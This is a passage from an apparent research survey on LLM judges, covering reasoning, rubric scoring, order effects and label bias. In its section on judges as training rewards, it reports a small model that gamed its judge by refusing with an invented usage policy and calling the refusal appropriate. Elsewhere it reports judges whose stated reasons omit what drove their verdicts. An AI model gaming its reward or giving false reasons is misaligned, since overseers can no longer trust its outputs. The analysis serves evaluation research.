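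One exception was difficult chat pairs, where naming an author changed slightly more verdicts with thinking on than off. Another was safety tasks, where the model was 95.3% accurate with a rubric and no thinking, compared with 87.7% with thinking and no rubric. A safety verdict depends on knowing the policy, which a judge may not be able to work out by reasoning about the answers.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) finds a similar division in its case studies. Reasoning helped judges that had to check steps, as in mathematics and code, and was mostly redundant where the better answer was obvious. In some cases it made the verdict worse by introducing irrelevant considerations.

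Larger reasoning models are still easy to mislead. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) added a false statement that most people preferred the worse answer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 73% to 37% on Emerton-DPO, a set of preference pairs. The table gives each judge's average drop in accuracy across four such sets.

| Judge | Reasoning model? | Average loss of accuracy (points) |
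|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, built on Llama 3.3 | Yes | 28 |

Wang, Lou and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are no more robust than others on preference data, though their figures slightly favour reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy than DeepSeek-V3 on all four datasets, and the reasoning version of Llama lost less than the original on three. But GPT-4o lost far less than either reasoning model, so other differences between models matter more than reasoning. The figures are also noisy. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on Emerton-DPO before any false statement ranged from 54% to 70% across the paper's experiments.

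DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shows how a false claim about majority opinion influences its verdict. The model typically began with its own assessment, noticed the conflict with the supposed majority, and then revised its standard until it favoured the popular answer. Committing to criteria is supposed to prevent this, but writing the reasoning before the verdict did not, because the false claim was in the prompt from the start and nothing held the judge to its first assessment.

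Accuracy also depended on the order of the answers. On Emerton-DPO, DeepSeek-R1 was right 85% of the time when the better answer came second and 60% when it came first. For DeepSeek-V3 the gap was wider, at 93% and 39%. Inserting a phrase that only resembles reasoning, such as "wait, let me think about it", between the answers made reasoning models favour the later one.

The evidence on length bias is also mixed. Thinking made the small Qwen judge harder to mislead with a longer answer, but Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on BiasBench's misleading pairs. Reasoning probably reduces length bias when the judge can check the content, and can increase it when extra detail gives the judge more to praise.

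### When a judge makes its decision

The order of the visible text shows which parts of it could have influenced the score, but not when the model reached that score. A reasoning model that prints its score first may already have written thousands of hidden tokens about the answers.

Some decisions, by contrast, form very early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models that decide whether to call an external tool. A linear probe could predict the decision from the model's activations, in some cases before the model had produced any reasoning. When they shifted the activations along the direction the probe had found, between 7% and 79% of decisions reversed, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new decision.

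*Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a related pattern in which a model is already confident of an answer but keeps writing out reasoning that doesn't show it. A judge that behaved this way would appear to follow commit-then-judge, but it would have settled on its verdict before writing the record.

On other tasks, the answer does emerge from the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) interrupted two small Qwen models after each step of their work on arithmetic word problems and asked for the answer. After one step, the models could answer fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually solved. In *Why2Speak* (2026), during the first three-quarters of a model's reasoning, a probe predicted its decision poorly, scoring 0.64 to 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the end of the reasoning, it scored 0.976.

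Neither kind of result is easy to interpret. As *Why2Speak* points out, activations at the end of the reasoning may contain information copied from the text the model has just written. Early signals can mislead too. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe for the final answer performed at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token before. In two model families, a probe placed just before the model mentioned a possible answer mostly picked up the answer about to be mentioned, not the one the model would finally choose. With another model and task, it mostly picked up the final answer.

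This matters for judges because their reasoning repeatedly names both candidates. If a probe outputs "answer A" halfway through the reasoning, that may reflect a decision or only that the next sentence is about answer A.

None of these experiments involved a judge. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studied judges, but it examined the layers of computation behind a verdict rather than the order of the written text. On adversarial pairs from LLMBar, 50 open models agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of each pair. A probe on the same models' activations reached 84.6%.

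Much of that figure comes from a quirk of the benchmark, where always picking the shorter answer scores 79.9%. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probe still scored 68.6%, against 50.7% with shuffled labels. The probe therefore found some information about the better answer that the judges' verdicts did not reflect. On two tasks where judges scored single answers against a rubric, probes had no advantage.

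Mukherjee and Sitaram also altered the activations of 41 of the judges. A change about 58% of the way through the layers could reverse the verdict, although the verdict was typically not readable until about 91%. Their experiments support the claims that a probe can read some information and that changing this information changes the verdict, but not that the judge normally uses it to decide. The same caution applies to claims that a judge had "already decided" before it wrote its reasons.

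### Whether the reasons explain the verdict

Even when a judge writes its reasoning before its verdict, the stated reasons may not be what caused the verdict. In the experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues, the judges' reasons rarely mentioned the labels that had influenced the verdicts, but the judges wrote those reasons afterwards. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) finds the same omission in models that reason before they decide.

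In its automated method, a model proposes features of the input that might influence decisions, and the system adds or removes each one. A feature counts as an unverbalised bias if it shifts decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. In one case, adding a single sentence about an applicant's religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan, though the financial details were identical. A model that writes its reasons first can therefore still omit a feature that affected its decision.

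Marioriyad and colleagues found the opposite error in a few judges, which often mentioned an author's ethnicity although that label had no consistent effect on their verdicts. A reader who treated every mention of a label as a sign of bias would have suspected the wrong label.

A judge's reasons can also support a wrong verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, examined the explanations for verdicts that contradicted human labels. The explanation supported the judge's verdict in 65.8% of these cases and supported the human label, contradicting the verdict, in about 18%. Checking for such contradictions would catch some errors but miss most wrong verdicts.

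Organising the reasoning under fixed criteria does not solve this, and Tapwal and colleagues found that it can increase a label's influence. If a judge can still choose what to write under each heading, the headings let its preference affect the reasoning at more points.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, models given a complete chain of reasoning tended to take the answer from its closing text instead of working through the steps again. If judges behave the same way, a sentence in the record that names a winner will affect the verdict more than the analysis before it.

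### Judges as training rewards

These differences matter most in training, where a model can learn to exploit any regular error in the judge that rewards it. In the training experiments of Liu and colleagues, which used gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard, reasoning judges gave better results than judges without reasoning. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge differed much less in their agreement with the gold standard on a fixed set of answers, so an ordinary test of the judges would hardly have predicted the difference in training results.

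The rewards used G-Eval's formula, which averages the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, to separate answers more finely. The judges without reasoning still failed with this formula, even when they were given rubrics that the gold-standard judge had written. The reasoning judges produced better models when they reasoned for longer.

The advantage depended on more than writing something before the score. The successful judges had first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning, and Liu and colleagues found this step essential. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone were not an adequate substitute. The result supports training a judge on good reasoning more than prompting an ordinary judge to write out its reasoning.

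"Better" here also means only that the gold-standard judge gave higher scores. The small Llama model that fooled it refused the user's request by citing a usage policy it had invented to fit the request, then added an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. This worked on gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, and on GPT-4.1 as the judge for Arena-Hard. The model had in effect written a framing cue into its own answer, and reasoning about the answer did not expose the cue.

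Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested output order directly. Their judges checked single answers to medical and scientific questions against a rubric, one criterion at a time, and returned true or false for each. The judge wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. They then trained two small models on the resulting rewards, and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded those models on four test sets. The table gives the average of the four scores.

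| Model in training | Judge | Critique, then verdict | Verdict only | Verdict, then critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.270 | 0.286 | 0.297 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.289 | 0.285 | 0.286 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.420 |

Giving a verdict and then a critique scored best or tied for best in 12 of the 16 individual comparisons, including all eight with the small Qwen judge but only four of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it, which cannot happen if the verdict comes first. GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, so it may have worked through the criterion before writing either the verdict or the critique, which would explain why their order made little difference.

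Inaccurate critiques can't be the whole explanation, though, because putting the critique after the verdict also beat having no critique, and a critique written after the verdict can't improve it. The request for a critique may have changed how the judge interpreted the task, as with the GPT-4 ratings of dialogues. Some gaps are also small compared with the variation between training runs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of verdicts by treating the majority vote of three stronger models as correct. Verdicts given before a critique were the most accurate in five of eight settings. When the verdict came first, the judge correctly passed more of the criteria that answers met than when the critique came first, but it also wrongly passed more of the criteria that answers failed. Verdicts without a critique changed least when the judge repeated the task.

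In seven of eight settings, the verdict and critique also agreed more often when the verdict came first. We would expect this from a critique written to defend a decision, and the agreement does not show whether the decision was right.

A judge's accuracy did not reliably predict how useful it was for training. When the judges gave ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, their verdicts were not consistently more accurate, but the models trained on those ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. During training, the model learns from differences in reward between eight answers to the same question, so it learns nothing when all eight receive the same reward. Ratings produced fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts.

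## Scoring each criterion before the overall verdict

When a judge reasons in free text, it also decides how to combine its observations. In a more structured record, the judge writes a separate result for each criterion, either a yes-or-no answer or a score, before any overall verdict. The designer can then have the judge look over these results and name a winner, or have a program combine them with a fixed formula.

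### What a fixed formula does

The usual formula is a weighted sum. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) uses one to score medical answers:

total(X) = Σ wⱼ · y(X, cⱼ),

where y(X, cⱼ) is 1 if answer X meets criterion cⱼ and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. The weights are whole numbers from −10 to 10 and depend on clinical severity. A negative weight belongs to a criterion that describes a fault, so an answer with that fault loses points.

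Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn, and the judge fills in this table:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Sets out the steps clearly | +2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends putting ice on the burn | −6 | No | Yes |
| Total | | 8 | 4 |

The formula chooses A. A judge that picks the winner itself might prefer B, which has all three good features while A has only two. But B's total is 10 − p, where p is the penalty for the ice, so B wins only when p is below 2. A judge that fills in this table and then chooses B has in effect cut the penalty from 6 to less than 2 after reading the answers. Some judges on RubricBench similarly noted a failed requirement and then ignored it.

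A fixed formula prevents this late change of weights. The same part scores always produce the same verdict, and anyone can redo the sum. But the formula can't correct wrong part scores or badly chosen weights. If the judge misses the ice, B scores 10 and wins. If the penalty is 1, B wins by 9 to 8 even though every part score is right.

A weighted sum also lets several small merits make up for one serious error. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, limits this by capping the score of any answer that contains a critical error, however good the rest of it is. Its rubrics divide the points for good features among four dimensions, with fixed totals of 20, 35, 30 and 15, and its formula penalises each error once.

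Scoring each answer in a separate call removes the order of the answers, but the criteria and the possible scores still have an order.

### Splitting a judgment into yes-or-no questions

*Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. et al., 2026) gives the usual argument for scoring each criterion separately. A single overall score requires the judge to combine many qualities into one number, which takes a strong model and hides the reasons for the result. A yes-or-no verdict on one criterion is easier to give.

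*Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) presents BinEval, a general method based on this idea. A model lists the requirements in a task prompt, breaks each into yes-or-no questions, and groups the questions under dimensions such as coherence. The judge answers each question independently. A dimension's score is the share of its questions answered "yes", so six out of eight gives 0.75. The overall score is the share of "yes" answers across all the questions, so a dimension with eight questions counts twice as much as one with four, even though the formula has no explicit weights.

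Cho and colleagues report that BinEval matches or beats G-Eval and other strong methods on three sets of human ratings, and does especially well on factual consistency. Its scores are also distributed more like human scores, whereas earlier judges gave too many texts nearly full marks. According to NotesByLex's summary of the paper, *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, BinEval with Claude had an average rank correlation of 0.563 with the human ratings on SummEval. G-Eval with GPT-4 scored 0.514. Because the two methods used different models, the questions may not account for the whole difference.

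G-Eval remained better on relevance. Relevance may be hard to split into separate questions, because a summary can pass many checks for relevant facts and still miss the article's main point. These results don't show whether a judge would give the same answers if the questions were in a different order or all in one prompt.

### When one criterion changes the verdict on another

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a study from August, tests exactly that. A judge should give the same verdict on a criterion r whichever other criteria appear beside it:

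verdict(r, given rubric R) = verdict(r, given rubric R′),

for any two rubrics R and R′ that both contain r. Rubric interference is a failure of this rule. The study measured it by having each judge assess every criterion in a separate call and then all the criteria of the same answer in one call.

The rubrics came from three sources. HealthBench supplied up to ten pass-or-fail criteria per conversation. ResearchQA scores scientific answers from 0 to 4 on up to eight criteria, and FLASK scores general answers from 1 to 5 on three criteria. The table shows how often the two procedures gave the same result before and after the training that the study proposes as a fix.

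| Judge | Rubrics | Same verdict on a criterion (%) | Same verdict on every criterion for an answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | HealthBench | 88.7 → 88.1 | 36 → 36 |
| Qwen3-32B | ResearchQA | 72.0 → 88.0 | 25 → 42 |
| Qwen3-32B | FLASK | 70.1 → 83.6 | 41 → 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HealthBench | 73.3 → 83.0 | 8 → 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ResearchQA | 71.1 → 85.3 | 12 → 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | FLASK | 60.9 → 72.2 | 24 → 41 |

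The last column overstates the disagreement, because one changed verdict breaks the match. A judge that repeats each verdict 88.7% of the time will repeat all ten only about 30% of the time if the changes are independent. Even so, more than a quarter of Qwen3-32B's scores changed on ResearchQA and FLASK. Run-to-run variation explains little of this, since repeated runs with the same rubric agreed on at least 98% of verdicts.

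The effect grew with the number of criteria. On ResearchQA, Qwen3-32B's scores moved by an average of 0.20 points when the prompt contained two criteria and 0.36 when it contained eight. Reordering the criteria or adding criteria from unrelated conversations also changed verdicts. Reasoning did not help much. Qwen3-14B gave the same score in both procedures 76.5% of the time with its thinking mode on and 76.8% with it off.

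In one FLASK example, an answer names a business term without citing a source. Qwen3-14B scored it 3 for comprehension, 3 for factual support and 4 for readability in separate calls. In a single call, comprehension rose to 4, factual support fell to 2 and readability stayed at 4. Both sets add up to 10, so an equally weighted total would not show the change. If factual support counted double, the total would fall from 13 to 12.

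The proposed fix, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), trains the judge to assess each criterion in a list as it would if that criterion were the only one. The judge writes an analysis of every criterion in one reply, and a program splits the reply into one passage per criterion. A slowly updated copy of the judge then processes each passage with only the relevant criterion in its prompt. Training moves the judge's word probabilities towards those of the copy. A second term in the training objective preserves the format of the reply. The training data also include shuffled rubrics and irrelevant criteria.

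SARA made most judges more consistent, as the table shows, but it treats the separate verdicts as the standard, and those verdicts may be wrong. On HealthBench, the study compared the original judges with GPT-4.1. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when it assessed criteria separately (83.0%) than together (81.5%), but Qwen3-8B agreed more often when it assessed them together (77.3%) than separately (72.9%). After training, Qwen3-8B's agreement in the single-call procedure fell to 73.1%, so it seems to have learned to reproduce the less accurate of its two procedures. The study also notes that related criteria can sometimes give a judge useful context.

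These are fairly small judges, and the test sets were small too, with about 50 HealthBench conversations and 100 ResearchQA answers.

### One call per criterion, or one for the whole rubric

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, September 2026) compared newer judges on a larger scale. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each gave 5,003 verdicts on nine sets of human-labelled material, including essays, dialogues and medical replies. Each judge first assessed one criterion per call, then assessed whole rubrics eight days later.

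Three judges and nine sets gave 27 comparisons of accuracy. Judging the whole rubric was significantly better in two and significantly worse in two. The two procedures were within five points of each other in 16 of the others, and the remaining seven were inconclusive.

Both gains came from ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, which the judges marked much more harshly than human raters. Seeing the whole rubric raised Luna's accuracy there from 14% to 20% and Gemini's from 30% to 36%, still far below the 51% that human raters reached. Across the other eight sets combined, accuracy changed by −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek, none of which was significant.

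Individual verdicts changed far more than accuracy did. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that differed between two runs, based on a sample of about 530 per judge.

| Judge | Separate criteria, run again eight days later | Whole rubric, run again | Separate criteria against whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.4 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.0 | 7.4 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.6 | 12.1 | 22.9 |

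The runs in the last column were also eight days apart, so the first column is the fairer baseline. Against it, the change of procedure added 6.5 points for Luna, 8.9 for Gemini and 3.3 for DeepSeek. Most of Luna's and DeepSeek's changed verdicts would probably have changed anyway. Rao and Callison-Burch use the repeated whole-rubric runs as their baseline and get 9.5, 3.5 and 10.3 points, each significantly above zero.

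Accuracy hardly changed, so the verdicts that changed must have gone from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong, or from one wrong score to another.

Separate calls also don't remove the errors that judges share. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, whichever procedure they used. If the same error appears in every judge's part scores, neither a formula for adding up those scores nor a vote among the judges can remove it.

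Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini, mainly because a judge has to write about every criterion in either case. *BADGER* (2026), which evaluates AI systems that answer business questions, scores six measures in one call. On 50 test cases, its scores differed from those of separate calls by less than 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and evaluation took about 65% less time. A few scores could still have changed much more than the average.

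### Order effects inside a rubric

A rubric that describes what each score from 1 to 5 means is a kind of multiple-choice question. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour an option because of its place in the list. They had six open models score the same texts with the five descriptions in ten orders, chosen so that every score appeared twice in every position. A judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time.

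On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B chose each option close to 20% of the time. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Giving them two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the order and labels of the scores on a scale affect the scores judges give, and recommends unusual layouts such as listing the highest score first. The direction of the bias varies between models, so no fixed layout is likely to suit every judge. A judge may also favour certain digits regardless of what they stand for. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests for this by reversing the scale, converting the scores back, and comparing the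 changes with those between reruns that leave the scale as it was.

Xu and colleagues then changed the order of the criteria in prompts that asked for several scores at once. In 58 of 60 tests, the score for a criterion depended significantly on its position. The gap between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest single gap was 0.80. The prompt allowed no explanations, so a judge that writes about each criterion first might be steadier.

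Shifts of this size can change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate answers to each question, first by their scores with the score descriptions in the standard order, then by their average scores over all ten orders. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of questions, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes probably come from ties, because a single order gives whole-number scores and averaging can separate answers that tied.

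Averaging over different orders is a remedy that takes little compute. When Xu and colleagues averaged over ten orders of the score descriptions, agreement with human ratings improved detectably in 8 of 12 cases, mostly for the judges with the strongest bias, and never detectably fell. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement from ten.

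### Criteria from the judge's own mistakes

Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026), in *SESSE*, combine part scores with a fixed vote. Their method, published in August, starts with an ordinary judge that compares 1,985 labelled pairs from RewardBench. The pairs it gets wrong supply the criteria, in five steps that give SESSE its name:

1. **Sketch.** The judge turns its mistakes into conditional questions. For instance, if the user asks for code, which answer handles errors better: A, B or not applicable?
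2. **Expand.** A program sorts these questions into 25 groups by similarity.
3. **Sort.** It ranks the questions in each group so that the first few differ from each other as much as possible.
4. **Summarize.** A model writes one general condition for each group and merges groups that mean nearly the same.
5. **Evaluate.** For a new pair, the judge selects the groups that apply and answers their questions one by one. The answer with more votes wins, and equal votes are a tie.

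Lee and colleagues tested SESSE on 1,000 other pairs from RewardBench and compared it with having the same judges reason step by step to a single verdict. The accuracy figures exclude pairs that SESSE scored as ties.

| Judge | Step-by-step reasoning (%) | SESSE (%) | Ties under SESSE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5 | 93.3 | 3.5 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0 | 82.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8 | 66.3 | 21.3 |

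The losses were significant for the two weaker judges but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Leaving out ties makes SESSE look slightly better, because the ordinary judge still got 69.5% of the tied pairs right. If each tie counts as half a correct verdict, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores about 91.8% with SESSE and 93.6% without it. SESSE therefore did not improve accuracy, even though it had drawn on nearly 2,000 labelled pairs from the same benchmark and the ordinary judge had not. Lee and colleagues report accuracy and ties, but not how often verdicts flip when the answers swap places.

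SESSE adds a record that someone can check. A reviewer who doubts a verdict can see which questions favoured A, which favoured B and which did not apply, and can ask a person or another model to answer one of them again. Lee and colleagues used the votes to sort the cases where SESSE and the ordinary judge disagreed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48% of these cases had many "not applicable" votes, which they interpret as a sign that the two answers were equally good. The answers in these pairs were somewhat more alike than average, which supports that interpretation, but the questions could also have missed the criterion that mattered.

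Scoring each criterion separately also helps to locate faults in the procedure. On requests that a model should refuse, explicit safety questions raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 75.9% to 91.5%. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, accuracy fell by 27% relative to the ordinary judge, because the judge selected safety questions that did not apply. A designer could fix how the judge selects questions without changing the rest of the procedure.

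SESSE needs about 282 calls to judge one pair with ten questions per group, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did just as well with two per group. Qwen2-VL-7B, the weakest judge, peaked at 66.3% whether it used its own questions or better ones written by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

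## Judging from a locked record of the evidence

SESSE fixes the rule for counting votes, but the judge can still read both answers each time it votes. A locked record is stricter, because the final step is meant to use only the judge's notes. If the lock works, a misleading label can affect the verdict only by affecting the notes.

Two experiments from 2026 tested this idea directly, with opposing results. Tapwal and colleagues found that locked notes made five small judges much less responsive to labels. Singh found that locked notes made two strong judges less consistent and moved their verdicts further from human preferences.

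### How Proof-Before-Preference works

In Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supporting every note with a quotation or an exact reference. It then uses the notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. Finally, it adds up the scores, normally with equal weights, and ranks the summaries.

Suppose the notes record a wrong date in summary A and no errors in summary B. A gets 3 for accuracy and 5 for each of the other three criteria, so B wins by 20 to 18. A label that makes A look better can't change this result unless it changes a note or moves the scores by at least two points. If both summaries get the same total, the verdict is a tie.

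Tapwal and colleagues compared this procedure with two simpler ones. In ordinary judging, the prompt asks for a verdict and a brief explanation. In structured judging, the prompt also names the four criteria, but nothing is locked. The judges were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Zephyr 7B.

Tapwal and colleagues needed summaries of equal quality to isolate the effect of labels. Judges chose a language model's summary over one from older software that extracts sentences from the source at least 97% of the time. The researchers therefore had one model write two paraphrases with the same content, and used such pairs for most of their tests. Two people each checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

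Each judge saw the pairs under five conditions:

- **Blind:** the summaries have no labels.
- **True:** the labels attribute summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to older software.
- **Flipped:** the two labels swap places, but the texts do not change.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry credible-looking badges that contain no useful information.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge decides with the flipped labels, then sees the true ones and decides again.

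On the paraphrase pairs, even the "true" labels are arbitrary, because the same model wrote both texts.

### Measuring the pull of a label

Tapwal and colleagues measure how the verdicts under each set of labels differ from the blind verdicts. Write F for the rise in the share of verdicts that favour the summary labelled as a language model's work, O for the rise in the share that favour the other summary, and T for the rise in the share of ties. A fall counts as zero. Then

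label anchoring = F / (F + O + T),

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. A value of 1 means that only the labelled favourite gained verdicts, and 0 means that it gained none.

For example, Gemma's ordinary verdicts favoured summary 1 on 540 of 1,000 pairs without labels and on all 1,000 with true labels. F is 0.46, O and T are zero, and label anchoring is 1.

Label anchoring is a proportion, so it can be high even when the verdict totals barely change. Under Proof-Before-Preference, true labels raised Qwen's verdicts for summary 1 from 58 to 68 and for summary 2 from 57 to 60, while ties fell from 885 to 872. Label anchoring is therefore 0.010 / 0.013, or 0.77, although the totals shifted by only 13 verdicts in 1,000. The size of F is at least as informative as the ratio.

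By that standard, the difference between the procedures is large. True labels moved verdicts towards summary 1 by 29 to 49 percentage points under ordinary judging, 55 to 71 points under structured judging, and at most 1 point under Proof-Before-Preference.

The table also shows how often each judge called a pair a tie when there were no labels, and how often it changed its verdict when the true labels replaced the flipped ones.

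| Judge | Ties: ordinary (%) | Ties: structured (%) | Ties: locked notes (%) | Changed: ordinary (%) | Changed: structured (%) | Changed: locked notes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 84 | 94 | 85 | 80 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 80 | 92 | 78 | 80 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 71 | 82 | 76 | 76 | 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 73 | 89 | 83 | 82 | 18 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0 | 74 | 90 | 82 | 80 | 15 |

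Tapwal and colleagues also changed the style of one summary by either adding redundant text or making its tone more confident. These changes moved verdicts towards the altered summary by 4 to 11 points under ordinary judging and 8 to 14 points under structured judging, but by no more than 2 points under Proof-Before-Preference. Naming criteria without locking the notes therefore made verdicts more sensitive to style. The researchers suggest that criteria such as fluency led the judges to favour an assertive tone.

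The paper's printed prompt for structured judging complicates this explanation. It puts the verdict before the explanation and has no field for notes or scores, so a judge that follows it names a winner before writing anything about the criteria. The result is a reason for caution about adding a list of criteria to a prompt, but it is weaker evidence about writing criterion-by-criterion reasoning first.

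### How much the label results can support

The paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds. Still, sampling error alone can't explain the main gap, between 5–22% and 76–85%, because with 1,000 pairs a rate near 20% or 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The cause of the gap is less clear.

Ties account for part of this result. On pairs with equal content, a judge that often returns a tie is usually right, and labels have little effect on its verdicts. But a judge that can't tell a good summary from a slightly worse one would get the same result. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) points out that a judge may notice a display of citations without turning it into a preference. Similarly, a tie can mean that the judge noticed the label without letting it affect the verdict, or that whole-number scores were too coarse to separate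 the texts.

The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Tapwal and colleagues tested summaries of clearly different quality, but they don't break those results down by procedure, so it is unknown whether locked notes preserve a justified preference. They also didn't measure agreement with people on such pairs.

Ordinary judging also looks worse than it should. The printed prompt allows a tie, yet none of the five judges ever chose one, and the paper's appendix describes these judges as unable to abstain. The prompt for structured judging adds only one sentence, which names the criteria, and it produced ties on 71% to 84% of the same pairs. If the ordinary judges could not in practice choose a tie, they had to pick between equivalent texts using something else, and the labels were one of the few differences between them.

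The comparison with structured judging is fairer, because both procedures produced many ties without labels. When true labels appeared, the tie rate fell to 8–22% under structured judging but stayed at 83–93% under Proof-Before-Preference. This is the study's best evidence that Proof-Before-Preference keeps labels from influencing verdicts.

Even so, the labels may not have worked as the study assumes. The table shows how many of 1,000 ordinary verdicts favoured summary 1 in each condition.

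| Judge | Blind | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The flipped labels moved all five judges' verdicts towards summary 1, whereas judges following the "language model" label should have moved towards summary 2. The anchoring measure is therefore 1 with true labels and 0 with flipped labels, which makes the judges look as if correct labels sway them strongly and wrong ones don't sway them at all. A simpler possibility is that adding any labels pushed these judges towards the first summary. Three of them chose summary 1 exactly as often under both sets of labels.

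Tapwal and colleagues report randomising the order of the summaries, which should cancel any preference for the first position if they matched the verdicts back to the original texts. But if they did, there is no obvious reason for the judges to prefer one of two equivalent paraphrases whichever label it had. Whatever the cause, an irrelevant addition to the prompt changed the verdicts, and Proof-Before-Preference largely prevented that. The data do not show that the judges favoured a particular author.

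The changes after the reveal are also hard to attribute to the labels. Mistral's ordinary verdicts favoured summary 1 on every pair, whether the labels were true or flipped. Replacing one set of labels with the other should therefore have changed nothing, yet Mistral revised 76% of its verdicts. Returning to a verdict may have been enough to make Mistral change it. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that judges were highly stable when they re-evaluated the same answers under neutral conditions, but often reversed their verdicts when challenged. A correction to the labels may act as such a challenge.

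Ties do not fully explain the lower revision rates under Proof-Before-Preference. Gemma returned a tie on 923 of 1,000 pairs with flipped labels but revised 22% of its verdicts, so at least 14% of all its verdicts must have changed from a tie to a winner.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. For structured judging with flipped labels, it reports that Qwen moved 66.6 points towards the summary the label favoured, but in the raw counts, verdicts for that summary fell from 104 to 42. The 66.6 points match the counts for placebo labels, which suggests that the two conditions were mixed up.

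The measure of how much the explanations changed is also doubtful. It runs from 0 for identical explanations to 1 for opposite ones, and two unrelated explanations should score about 0.5. The paper reports 0.75 to 0.81 for explanations of the same verdict on the same texts, which would make them less alike than unrelated texts. The numbers may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a threshold, a measure the paper also defines, but either way they are weak evidence about the judges' explanations.

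Finally, it is unclear how strictly the procedure limited the judge to its notes. The written description has separate turns for notes, scores and the ranking, but the printed prompt combines the instructions for these steps and includes the source document, both summaries and both labels. The instructions are to use only the notes, but the judge can still see the texts and labels and may use them anyway. If the experiment used this prompt as printed, it tested an instruction to rely on the notes while the other material was still available.

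### Taking the answers away from the final step

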